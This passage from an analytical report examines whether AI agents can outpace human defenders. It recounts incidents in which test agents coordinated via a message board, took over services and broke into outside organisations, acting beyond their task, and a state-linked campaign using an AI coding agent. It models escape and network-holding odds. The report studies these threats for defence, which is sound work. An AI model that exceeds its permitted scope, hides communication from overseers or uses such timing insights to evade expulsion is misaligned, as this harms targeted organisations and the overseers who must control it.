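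The agents' reaction to the lockout is the best evidence of how they dealt with human defenders. They hardly seem to have recognised the lockout as a defence. In three examples from METR, one agent decided that its access had expired and waited, another guessed that a service was overloaded and also waited, and a third told the board that a credential no longer worked. None of the three mentioned a person shutting it out, whereas the agent on GitHub argued with its accuser.

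Three examples can't show how all the remaining agents reacted. noze lists "persistence" and "cleanup" among the activity of 13 July, so some agents may have prepared for a response. The remaining agents also had little reason to fight to keep their access, because the search had found nothing useful about the scorer and most of the group had already left.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

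Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own network, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and OpenAI did not know that the agents were responsible for the intrusion.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test whose agents were communicating | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | An outage, then evidence that agents had taken over an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and paused some tests |
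| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about activity on its own research systems | Began an investigation and stopped active ExploitGym runs soon afterwards |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and linked the two incidents |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes the last step in attributing the intrusion. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. Attribution came nine days after the first break-in and a week after the lockout. It also depended on the alert of 19 July, which the agents triggered by attacking OpenAI's own systems. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, the link might have taken longer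 to find.

Agents were already exchanging messages in May, and an internal team saw some of this at the time. In early July, staff deleted the messages and closed the route that agents had used to take over the internal service. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company "missed and failed to act on".

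The clean-up in early July was the deliberate human response that the agents came closest to overcoming. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and METR found that agents had a new way to communicate within about 20 hours of the first runs it examined. But these were new runs, and nothing in METR's account suggests the agents knew that people had closed the old route. OpenAI notes that some of the agents were copies of a model that had been training while the earlier message board existed, so the habit may have come from training.

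OpenAI also took time to stop the agents after it knew about them. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the machines and faced no organised resistance to the shutdown. An escaped agent running on other people's computers would presumably take longer to remove.

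Most of this account of the response comes from OpenAI. The company's outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. However, METR's agreed scope did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, or anything that happened after 13 July. METR therefore could not establish how well the response worked, or whether agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

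### Delays in discovering other cases

| Agents' activity in 2026 | Began | Found | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face for weaknesses | 13 May | September | An independent researcher |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal OpenAI service | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI, after an outage |
| OpenAI agents attack other OpenAI systems | 9 July | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring |
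| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | About 13 July | Hugging Face |
| AISI's agents act against outside developers | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's monitoring and, separately, a student |

The longest delay in the table is about four months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* credits the discovery to Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a 27-year-old in Germany. He found that agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for a way in. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August, but researchers thought the probing went further than the company had described. There is no evidence that the probing led to a break-in.

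Two other cases also took a long time to come to light. An intrusion into a Medicare portal in June became known in August, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. Disclosure can come well after discovery, so the first break-in by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for at most about four months, and possibly much less.

We only know about intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the delays in those cases don't show how long security teams generally take to notice an AI intruder. If agents carried out 50 noisy intrusions and 50 quiet ones, and people discovered 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, the known cases would be 40 noisy intrusions and five quiet ones. Anyone studying only those 45 would conclude that agents are nearly always noisy, even though half of all the intrusions were quiet. Quiet intrusions would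 also tend to take longer to find, so the average delay among known cases would be too short.

Discovery also depends on who keeps records. In several of the year's cases, a later review of logs, not the target, uncovered the incident. AI developers usually have transcripts of their tests and can search them for earlier incidents once they know what to look for, but a criminal who used an agent would not publish the transcript. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, so even developers' own accounts are incomplete.

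Public cases can also make agents look more successful than they are, because an attempt that a firewall blocks in the first minute rarely becomes news. Nobody knows how many organisations agents have tried and failed to enter, so the public cases show what can happen but can't provide a success rate.

### Success against an unaware organisation

The agents met almost no human resistance before 13 July. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether they could keep their access over a long period while people looked for them, changed the network and asked others for help.

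Suppose two hypothetical groups of agents both break into an unsuspecting company 90% of the time. Once people respond, the first group keeps its access in 10% of cases and the second in 90%, so their overall success rates are 9% and 81%. Up to 13 July, the Hugging Face intrusion would have looked the same with either group. The lockout is only slight evidence that the agents were like the first group, because most of them had stopped by then and the rest had little to gain from keeping their access.

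The intrusion is still alarming for other reasons. One of the investigators, writing personally for Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Hundreds of agents joined an attack that they organised themselves, and METR found that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. This is stronger evidence about what agents may do, and how many may do it together, than about whether people can defeat them.

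The weeks before discovery may be the more worrying part for loss of control. OpenAI let the tests continue because it did not understand what the agents were doing. It could have ended the tests at any point, so the agents had not escaped its control in the strict sense.

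## Speed of AI agents against human response times

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did most of their work over a weekend, before anyone acted on the alerts. Speed is perhaps the most common reason people expect AI agents to beat human defenders. People who make this argument often draw on the decision cycle, a model of conflict that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed in the 1970s.

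### The decision cycle

In Boyd's model, each side in a conflict repeatedly observes what is happening, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides what to do, and acts. Suppose an intruder logs in to a company's network with a stolen password. A defender sees the log-in, works out that it isn't the employee's, decides to disable the account and does so. If the intruder has created a second account by then, disabling the first no longer keeps them out, and the defender has to start again. A side with a shorter cycle can keep its opponent acting on outdated information, and Boyd thought this could defeat a stronger force. The security industry has adopted the idea. CrowdStrike (2026) quotes Adam Meyers, one of its executives, as saying "security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win".

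The claim assumes that both sides understand the situation about equally well. In the Alias Robotics experiment, the defender that noticed the intruder sooner lost more machines because it then responded in the wrong way. The claim also assumes that the exchange continues, but a defender can end it by unplugging a machine, however many cycles the intruder has completed.

"Speed" can mean at least three things here:

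- actions per second
- the time an agent takes to reach its goal
- the time it takes to change its plan after a setback

The time an AI agent takes to reach its goal determines how long defenders have to respond, however fast its individual actions are. A program can guess thousands of passwords a second and never get in. On the Zero Energy range, the median time to reach the goal was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. In hacking competitions, the best AI teams solved challenges several times faster than the best human teams. Nobody resisted the AI in either setting.

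Boyd's argument depends most on how quickly an agent changes its plan, but there is little evidence about that. The closest evidence is from CyberArena, where the quickest entrant took a median of 2.3 minutes to make a first repair, though many of those repairs may not have followed a setback. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, two of the three whose reactions METR described waited for their access to return.

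### The GTG-1002 campaign

Most public evidence on how fast AI agents work in deliberate attacks comes from one campaign. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. People chose the targets, and software they had built divided the work among many copies of Claude.

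| Aspect of the campaign | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Requests at the peak | Thousands, often several per second |
| Share of tactical work done by Claude | 80% to 90% |
| Critical human decisions per campaign | Perhaps 4 to 6 |
| Finding and exploiting a weakness (example) | Claude 1 to 4 hours, people 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting a database (example) | Claude 2 to 6 hours, people 5 to 20 minutes |
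| Successful intrusions | "A handful" of roughly 30 |
| Investigation after detection | 10 days |

Anthropic first reported a peak of "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure a day later. Accounts that repeat the original figure overstate the rate by a factor of several hundred or more.

Even at several requests a second, each stage took hours. Human review took up only about 1% to 14% of the working time in Anthropic's two examples. But Claude did not start the next step until a person had reviewed the last one, according to Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, so a result that came in just after six on a Friday could have waited 63 hours for approval. An agent that had escaped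 control would not wait for approval, so it might move faster than GTG-1002 did.

The reviews also caught mistakes. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have log-in details that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. An agent with nobody to check its work might waste hours on such errors. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that this problem is fading rapidly. They note that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, now receive more reports of genuine flaws than before AI, even though AI still writes many of the reports. Reporting flaws is easier than running an intrusion, but GPT-6.2 Astra's unaided success on Zero Energy also supports their argument.

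If "a handful" means three to five, the hackers succeeded against 10% to 17% of their targets. Anthropic doesn't explain what stopped the other attempts, which may have failed because of fixed defences, alert staff, Claude's errors or Anthropic's own bans. Anthropic also gives no figure for how long Claude took to change course after a failure. The campaign therefore shows how fast an AI-assisted attack can proceed, but not how much that speed helped against a security team that was fighting back.

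The ten-day investigation took 40 times as long as the longest database extraction in Anthropic's example. The comparison is a little unfair to the investigators, who were mapping the whole campaign and banned accounts as they found them. But they had an advantage that the targets lacked, because the hackers depended on Anthropic's servers.

### Criticisms of Anthropic's account

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objects that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, agreed and added that defenders could already detect all the techniques described. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Outsiders without those indicators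 still cannot check Anthropic's account.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks AI accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done. Network scanners sent many requests a second long before language models existed, and Claude was using scanners. The pace of requests, which Anthropic treats as proof that Claude was working autonomously, therefore shows only that some software was. The hours of work between short human reviews are better evidence of autonomy, though Anthropic is the only source for those too.

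Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people were manipulating him to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour their own companies. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, but neither remark is evidence about what the hackers did.

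Dan Tentler, a security company founder quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else does. Later results have weakened his objection about what the models are able to do. They are weaker evidence about whether models would cooperate with attackers, because AISI tested the Astra models with OpenAI's safeguards switched off.

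Klein described the campaign more modestly than some of the coverage did. He said that building the software framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, and that without AI the campaign would have needed about ten people. On that account, AI mainly let a few operators do the work of a larger team.

### How quickly human defenders respond

The usual measure of response is dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone discovers the intrusion. The figures below come mostly from companies that investigate intrusions and also sell security products or services. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations by Google's incident-response business during 2025. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives figures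 from IBM's annual study of breached organisations.

| Source | Measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Median dwell time, all cases | 14 days |
| Mandiant | Median dwell time, espionage | 122 days |
| Sophos | Median dwell time, all cases | 3 days |
| Sophos | Median dwell time, customers it already monitored | 2 days |
| SecureWorld, on IBM's study | Mean time to identify a breach | 183 days |
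| SecureWorld, on IBM's study | Mean further time to contain it | 64 days |

The gaps between these figures partly reflect who the clients and attackers were. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days to 14, and it attributes much of the rise to espionage groups and to North Koreans who take IT jobs under false identities. Both try to stay hidden for months. IBM's figures are means, which a few very long cases can pull up.

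Only IBM's figures include the time taken to remove an intruder. Dwell time can also end without the defenders succeeding. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the breach from the attackers, who had usually finished by then. According to Sophos, data theft typically happened 78.8 hours after an attack began and less than two hours before detection.

Figures for attackers' speed tend to emphasise the extremes. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) says that intruders went from entry to data theft in 72 minutes "in the fastest cases". SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) explains that this figure covers the fastest quarter of intrusions, and that it was 285 minutes a year earlier. The typical time Sophos reports is about 66 times longer than the 72 minutes. CrowdStrike puts the average "breakout time", which is how long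 a criminal takes to get from first access to another machine, at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

Some of the acceleration comes from preparation. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The groups now arrange the hand-off beforehand and install the second group's tools during the first break-in, so the drop doesn't mean anyone is deciding faster.

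Palo Alto Networks advises companies to contain threats "at machine speed", and it sells products for doing so. But its competitor Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Sophos, another competitor, found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases. The statistics therefore show how people responded to intruders who were mainly human, before the models of 2026. They also leave out intruders that a company's own staff removed quickly, since the company would have little reason to call in outside investigators.

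### An illustrative model of expulsion

A simple model can show how the time an attack takes and the defenders' delay interact. Suppose that defenders expel intruders at a constant rate, with an average delay of D hours. In any short period of length Δ, the chance of expulsion is then about Δ/D, however long the intruder has been there. Divide an attack lasting T hours into n short periods. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − T/(nD))^n, and as the periods get shorter this approaches

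p(success) = exp(−T/D).

The earlier Zero Energy example, with a 5% chance of expulsion each hour, uses the same model with D at about 19.5 hours. The table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and the two Astra models' median runs on that range. In the last two rows, median dwell times are treated as median expulsion times and divided by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to get the mean, which is longer than the median when the expulsion rate is constant.

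| Average delay before expulsion, D | T = 5.3 hours | T = 15.4 hours | T = 42.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 1 in 5 million | Almost nil |
| 5 hours | 35% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 53% | 17% |
| 4.3 days (Sophos' median of 3 days) | 95% | 86% | 66% |
| 20 days (Mandiant's median of 14 days) | 99% | 97% | 92% |

These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody defended Zero Energy in real time, and defenders who discover an intruder still have to remove it, so the last two rows overstate how well the defenders would do.

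The attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of T to D, so it stays the same if the attacker and its opponents both become twice as fast. Halving D squares that chance, so defenders gain a lot from moderate improvements. Against a 15.4-hour attack, cutting the delay from 24 hours to 12 reduces the chance from 53% to 28%. This fits the claim by Mittelsteadt and colleagues that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success.

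The same team warns that defences which rely on human analysis may soon become ineffective. The model supports this warning for attacks that take minutes, but not for attacks that take most of a day. To stop 95% of 15.4-hour attacks, defenders would need an average delay of no more than about five hours, which people can achieve if somebody is watching. But newer AI models may need much less than 15 hours, and the allowable delay shrinks proportionally.

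### Parallel attempts

An agent that can run many copies of itself can attack many organisations at once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If an agent attacked 30 organisations, roughly as many as GTG-1002 did, and defenders had a 95% chance of stopping each attack, the chance that at least one attack would succeed is 79%. With a 24-hour delay and 42.6-hour attacks, making ten attempts instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 17% to 84%. Shared warnings, as on GitHub, would reduce these figures.

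Extra copies help less inside a single network. Suppose ten agents divide the work perfectly and finish in a tenth of the time. Suppose also that each is as likely to be noticed per hour as a lone agent, and that defenders who notice one expel them all. The rate of expulsion is then ten times higher for a tenth of the time, so the chance of success is still exp(−T/D). The same is true of one agent that works ten times faster and leaves ten times as many traces per hour. Speed helps an intruder only if the traces left per hour increase by a smaller factor than the speed. Sophos makes a similar point about human attackers, who may leave more traces than they intend when quick defenders put them under pressure.

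### Where the assumptions fail

Defenders expel intruders more slowly when staff are away, and in Sophos' cases attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. An average expulsion time of 24 hours might combine one hour on a weekday afternoon with two days over a weekend, and an intruder who could choose when to start could pick the weekend and have the two days.

Defenders also have to notice an intruder before they can remove it. If noticing and removal each take 12 hours on average, the average total is still 24 hours, but the attacker's chance of success becomes (1 + T/12) · exp(−T/12). That chance rises from 80% to 93% for a 5.3-hour attack and from 53% to 63% for a 15.4-hour one, but falls from 17% to 13% for a 42.6-hour one. Very fast attackers benefit because they can often finish before defenders notice them.

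The model also treats T as fixed, but defenders can make an attack take longer without ending it, and how much longer depends on how quickly the agent changes plan. Suppose defenders set a 15.4-hour attack back four times, for example by changing passwords. If the agent needs ten minutes to find a new approach each time, its chance of success with a 24-hour delay hardly changes, at 51%. If it needs ten hours each time, its chance falls to 10%. An agent that fails to recognise a deliberate block, as some of those at Hugging Face apparently did, could lose most of its advantage in this way.

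Finally, the formula counts an attack as a success once the agent reaches its goal. That suits theft, because the owners can't get a stolen secret back. An agent trying to stay out of human control would also have to keep what it had taken. If it needed to hold a network for a further H hours, its chance of success would be exp(−(T + H)/D). With a 24-hour delay, a 15.4-hour break-in followed by a week of continuous control succeeds about once in 2,100 attempts. An instantaneous break-in would improve that only to about once in 1,100, because the agent would still have to hold the network for the week. At a company that takes 20 days on average to find and remove an intruder, even the slower attack would succeed about 68% of the time.

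### Automated defence and switching machines off

Defenders can use AI to work faster too. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), half of 602 breached organisations used AI agents to look for, respond to or contain threats. IBM, which sells such tools, estimates that AI and automation reduce the cost of a breach by $1.93 million on average. Better-run organisations may be more likely to automate, which could explain some of the saving. The study covered only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it can't measure how many breaches automation prevented.

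Faster detection doesn't guarantee a faster response, since alerts can still wait for a person, as they did at Hugging Face. Letting software act by itself would remove that delay, but the software could disconnect machines unnecessarily. If it examined 5,000 harmless events a day and wrongly isolated a machine after 0.1% of them, it would disconnect five machines a day. An intruder could also deliberately trigger it to shut down machines that the defenders needed. Companies may therefore prefer to automate small, reversible steps, such as isolating one laptop, and leave larger ones to people. Mandiant recommends stopping intrusions while they still affect a single system, when those small steps are most likely to be enough.

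Defenders don't need to match an agent's speed to isolate a machine or cut its power. One decision stops the agent on that machine, whether it makes several requests a second or one a day. This is a serious objection to the idea that the faster side must win, but it holds only if people know which machines the agent is using, still control them and are willing to lose whatever else runs on them. Meeting those conditions can take much longer than the shutdown itself. In July, AISI took at least two days to notice what its agents were doing and about an hour to stop them. If detection takes three days, reducing the shutdown from an hour to a minute shortens the total response by little more than 1%.

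## Whether task horizon predicts performance against opponents

An agent's speed is only useful if it can do the work, and task horizon is the usual measure of what it can do. If task horizons predicted results against opponents, researchers could use METR's chart in place of many expensive contests and exercises.

Task horizon could predict which models do better against opponents (rank), and it could also predict how often a particular model will win (level). The evidence that it predicts rank is limited but favourable. There is hardly any evidence that it predicts level, and some evidence that it doesn't.

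### One general ability

Task horizon might predict performance against opponents because models' scores on different tests tend to rise together. A model that is good at programming is usually also good at maths contests and science questions. A single statistical dimension, called a general capability factor, accounts for much of this shared variation. If success against opponents also depends on this factor, tests without opponents give some evidence of how well a model will do against opponents.

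The standard way to extract such a factor is principal component analysis. Start with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per test. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test dominates because its scores are more spread out. Then look for the set of weights (with squares adding up to 1) that makes the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible between models. That sum is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is its own variance divided by the number of tests. If every pair among m tests has the same positive correlation ρ, the share is

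share = (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.6, their first principal component explains 64% of the variance in scores. With ten uncorrelated tests it would explain 10%, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a similar idea in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model.

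CyberArena reports a correlation of 0.85 between attack and defence. With only these two measures, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. But both measures came from the same matches, played with the same software tools. The result suggests a common ability within hacking contests, but gives little evidence about whether that ability also shows up in tests without opponents.

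Kwa and colleagues at METR compared pairs of models across tasks and found an average correlation of 0.73, which means that tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others too. Because it compares models rather than abilities, this correlation does not establish a general factor. Some of the agreement comes from task length, and the average falls to 0.40 once they measure success relative to what each model's horizon predicts. Models therefore share some strengths and weaknesses that length does not explain. This could help people facing an unfamiliar agent, because a weakness found in one model might well exist in another.

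Kwa and colleagues reviewed agents' transcripts and found that newer models had improved greatly on several kinds of task, including those that required "defeating an opposing strategy". This is more direct evidence that general progress is linked to success against an opponent, at least a simple one. However, they give no success rates for these tasks, and the suite contains very few of them.

Release dates also complicate the case for a general factor. Developers train later models with more computing power and better methods, so almost every score rises with release date. Two scores that both rise over time will be correlated even if neither ability contributes to the other. That correlation can still help predict whether next year's models will do better against opponents than this year's, but it is less reliable for comparing two models released in the same month.

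### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether time horizons are also growing outside METR's own software and research tasks. None of the existing benchmarks it used was a contest against an opponent. For many of them, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed how steeply success falls with task length instead of estimating it.

| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
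|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful, because length hardly affected success | – |

These results are encouraging for predicting which models will do better against opponents, because models improved in every field and METR found no clear case of growth slower than exponential. Predicting how well a given model will do looks harder. A model with a 100-minute horizon in programming might have had a horizon of one to two and a half minutes when it had to operate a computer through its screen, and nobody could have worked out the second figure from the first. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable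 work to range over several orders of magnitude, and horizons in contests with opponents could fall anywhere in that range.

Of these fields, self-driving comes closest to involving opposition, because other road users act independently of the car. It also improved the most slowly. This is weak evidence that other people's actions slow progress, since the self-driving figure covers one company's product and driving differs from programming in many other ways. Other road users are also trying to avoid a collision rather than defeat the car.

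AI agents have improved at hacking without opponents at roughly the same rate as at programming. AISI estimates the longest hacking task, measured by how long an expert would take, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. METR's comparable figure for software was about 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend. A general factor would produce similar growth in hacking and programming, although developers may also have trained their models hard on both.

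AISI did not extend this conclusion to opponents, stating that the evidence does not show "how these capabilities will perform against defended enterprise systems". Even without a defender, its tests were poor predictors of how often models would succeed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in the limited suite, but they solved The Last Ones in at most six of ten runs. Lower success was to be expected on a much longer task, but the suite could not indicate how much lower because both models had almost mastered it.

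### Messy tasks

METR has looked at whether agents do worse under realistic conditions than their horizons predict. Two contractors and a researcher labelled its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" and scored each task by how many applied. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, but had improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks and the less messy half.

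Several of the 16 factors are relevant to opposition.

| Factor | What it covers | Link to opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal behaviour exploited | Other agents or programs take advantage of the agent's weaknesses | Direct |
| Dynamic environment | The setting changes even if the agent does nothing | Defenders change a network, but so do ordinary updates |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak human would have more than a 20% chance of making a permanent error in the first half of the task | Being noticed can be such an error |
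| Not easily resettable | The agent cannot readily return to the starting state | Defenders remember earlier attempts |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with other agents or manage several live processes | Several agents may have to respond to a defender together |

Only the first of these requires an opponent. Kwa and colleagues do not give the number of tasks with each factor, so their results can't show the effect of opposition separately. The number with an opponent must be small, because they describe almost the whole suite as static and forgiving. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8.

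The similar trend on messier tasks is weak evidence about contests because the messiness score gives every factor the same weight. A task with an unusual constraint and no automatic scoring gets the same score as one with an active opponent and a changing environment. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect of messiness on those models and describe later ones poorly.

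In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this result should have been the headline, rather than the famous chart. Those models are now well over a year old, and their low scores partly reflect length, because messier tasks also tend to be longer. Still, he is right that an agent's overall average can hide poor results under more realistic conditions. Attacking a network defended by a security team would probably be messier than most of the tasks in METR's messier half.

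Witkin also suggests that models may have memorised some answers. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of longer tasks in the study and found that 11 had published solutions. A memorised solution can raise a model's horizon without making it better at handling new situations. Real attackers do benefit from knowing published flaws, but a defender who changes the network during an attack reduces that benefit.

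A later attempt to explain why models do unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks mostly failed. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* compares the results of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with what their horizons predicted. The author had GPT-5.4 label each task for about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily undo its mistakes. Of the features the author had expected to matter, only whether an agent could solve the task with known approaches was significant, and only barely. None of the features concerned an opponent. The author blames the null result mainly on the method and the data, which seems reasonable. But it means nobody can yet use a task's features to correct an agent's horizon, even when no opponent is involved.

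### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Critics have also questioned whether how long a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, while Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and questions whether Amundsen's achievement was in any coherent sense three-fifths as hard. It also gives the example of persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, where the difficulty comes from another person's will. An opponent adds this kind of difficulty. The agent that argued with people on GitHub failed because the maintainer could refuse, not because it lacked working hours.

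One reply to the post compares the horizon trend to scaling laws, which are useful for forecasting even though nobody has derived them from first principles. The comparison supports forecasts for the kinds of task on which METR observed the trend, but not for contests, where nobody has yet measured a comparable trend.

A change that makes a task slower for people can make it easier for an agent. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones in a task that requires finding a fact in a folder of documents. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. The original instructions referred to the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. This is one task and an old model, but it suggests that measures that slow down human intruders need separate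 tests against agents.

Another criticism is that a horizon adds little to an average score. *How to game the METR plot* finds roughly the same upward trend using only models' overall success rates, regardless of which tasks they solved. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the curve METR fits, but arises because task lengths in the suite are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a steady rate.

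Both points can be true, and together they make horizon look like another measure of general ability. It can still predict rank, but large ratios between horizons become less impressive. Another commenter shows this with scores on the underlying tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. These ratios don't imply that Opus 4.5 would win two or three times as often against an opponent.

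Training can widen the gap between a model's scores and its real performance. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limits of horizons that developers can train models on almost any automatically scored task, so it is hard to design one that does not overestimate what models can do elsewhere. CyberArena also scores matches automatically, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar matches. The model's ranking would then rise faster than its ability to handle people who do not follow the contest's rules.

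### An illustrative effective horizon

A simple model can show how opposition might change an agent's task horizon. It extends the earlier model of expulsion, in which defenders remove an intruder at a constant rate, so that the agent can also fail on its own.

Suppose that an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate λ. Its chance of completing a task of t hours without opposition is exp(−λt). By definition this is 50% when t equals h, so λ = ln 2 / h. If opponents also expel the agent at rate r, and the two risks are independent, the chance of success becomes

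p(success) = exp(−(ln 2 / h + r) · t).

The effective horizon is the value of t at which this is 50%:

effective horizon = ln 2 / (ln 2 / h + r).

If an agent has a task horizon h of 16 hours and its opponents take 8 hours on average to expel it, r is 1/8 per hour and the effective horizon is about 4.1 hours. Doubling h to 32 hours raises the effective horizon to only about 4.7 hours.

| Horizon without opposition | Effective horizon, mean expulsion after 8 hours | Effective horizon, mean expulsion after 24 hours |
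|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 16 hours | 4.1 hours | 8.2 hours |
| 32 hours | 4.7 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 64 hours | 5.1 hours | 13.2 hours |
| Unlimited | 5.5 hours | 16.6 hours |

The order of the agents never changes, but the gaps between them shrink. If opponents expel agents after 8 hours on average, the agent with a 64-hour horizon has only 2.2 times the effective horizon of the one with a 4-hour horizon. Even an agent that never made a mistake would have an effective horizon of only 5.5 hours, because opponents would expel it within that time in half of its attempts. In this model, h predicts the agents' rank perfectly when they all face the same opponents, but predicting their effective horizons also requires r.

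The effective horizon grows much more if more capable agents are also harder to expel. If doubling h also halved r, the effective horizon would double from 4.1 to 8.2 hours. If r instead fell by a quarter, the effective horizon would rise to 6.0 hours. Much of the disagreement about what long horizons imply for loss of control could therefore stem from different assumptions about how quickly r falls as models improve. No published test measures this. The obvious experiment would be to run several generations of models against the same defenders and record how long each survived.

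The calculation assumes that an agent takes one hour to do what would take a person one hour. This matters because horizons are measured in hours of human work, while defenders respond in clock time. An agent that worked four times as fast as a person would face a quarter of the risk of expulsion for each hour's worth of human work. The 16-hour agent's effective horizon would then be 9.3 hours of human work, if working faster didn't make the agent easier to notice. At half a person's speed, its effective horizon would be 2.4 hours.

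The assumption of a constant failure rate is also a simplification, related to an exponential model that METR attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. A constant rate implies that an agent's 50% horizon is about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six. Using METR's S-shaped curve instead, with the slope from the earlier examples, gives an effective horizon of 3.6 hours for the 16-hour agent and 4.2 hours for the 32-hour one. The choice of curve therefore makes little difference to the result, and r matters far more.

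### Comparing the rankings

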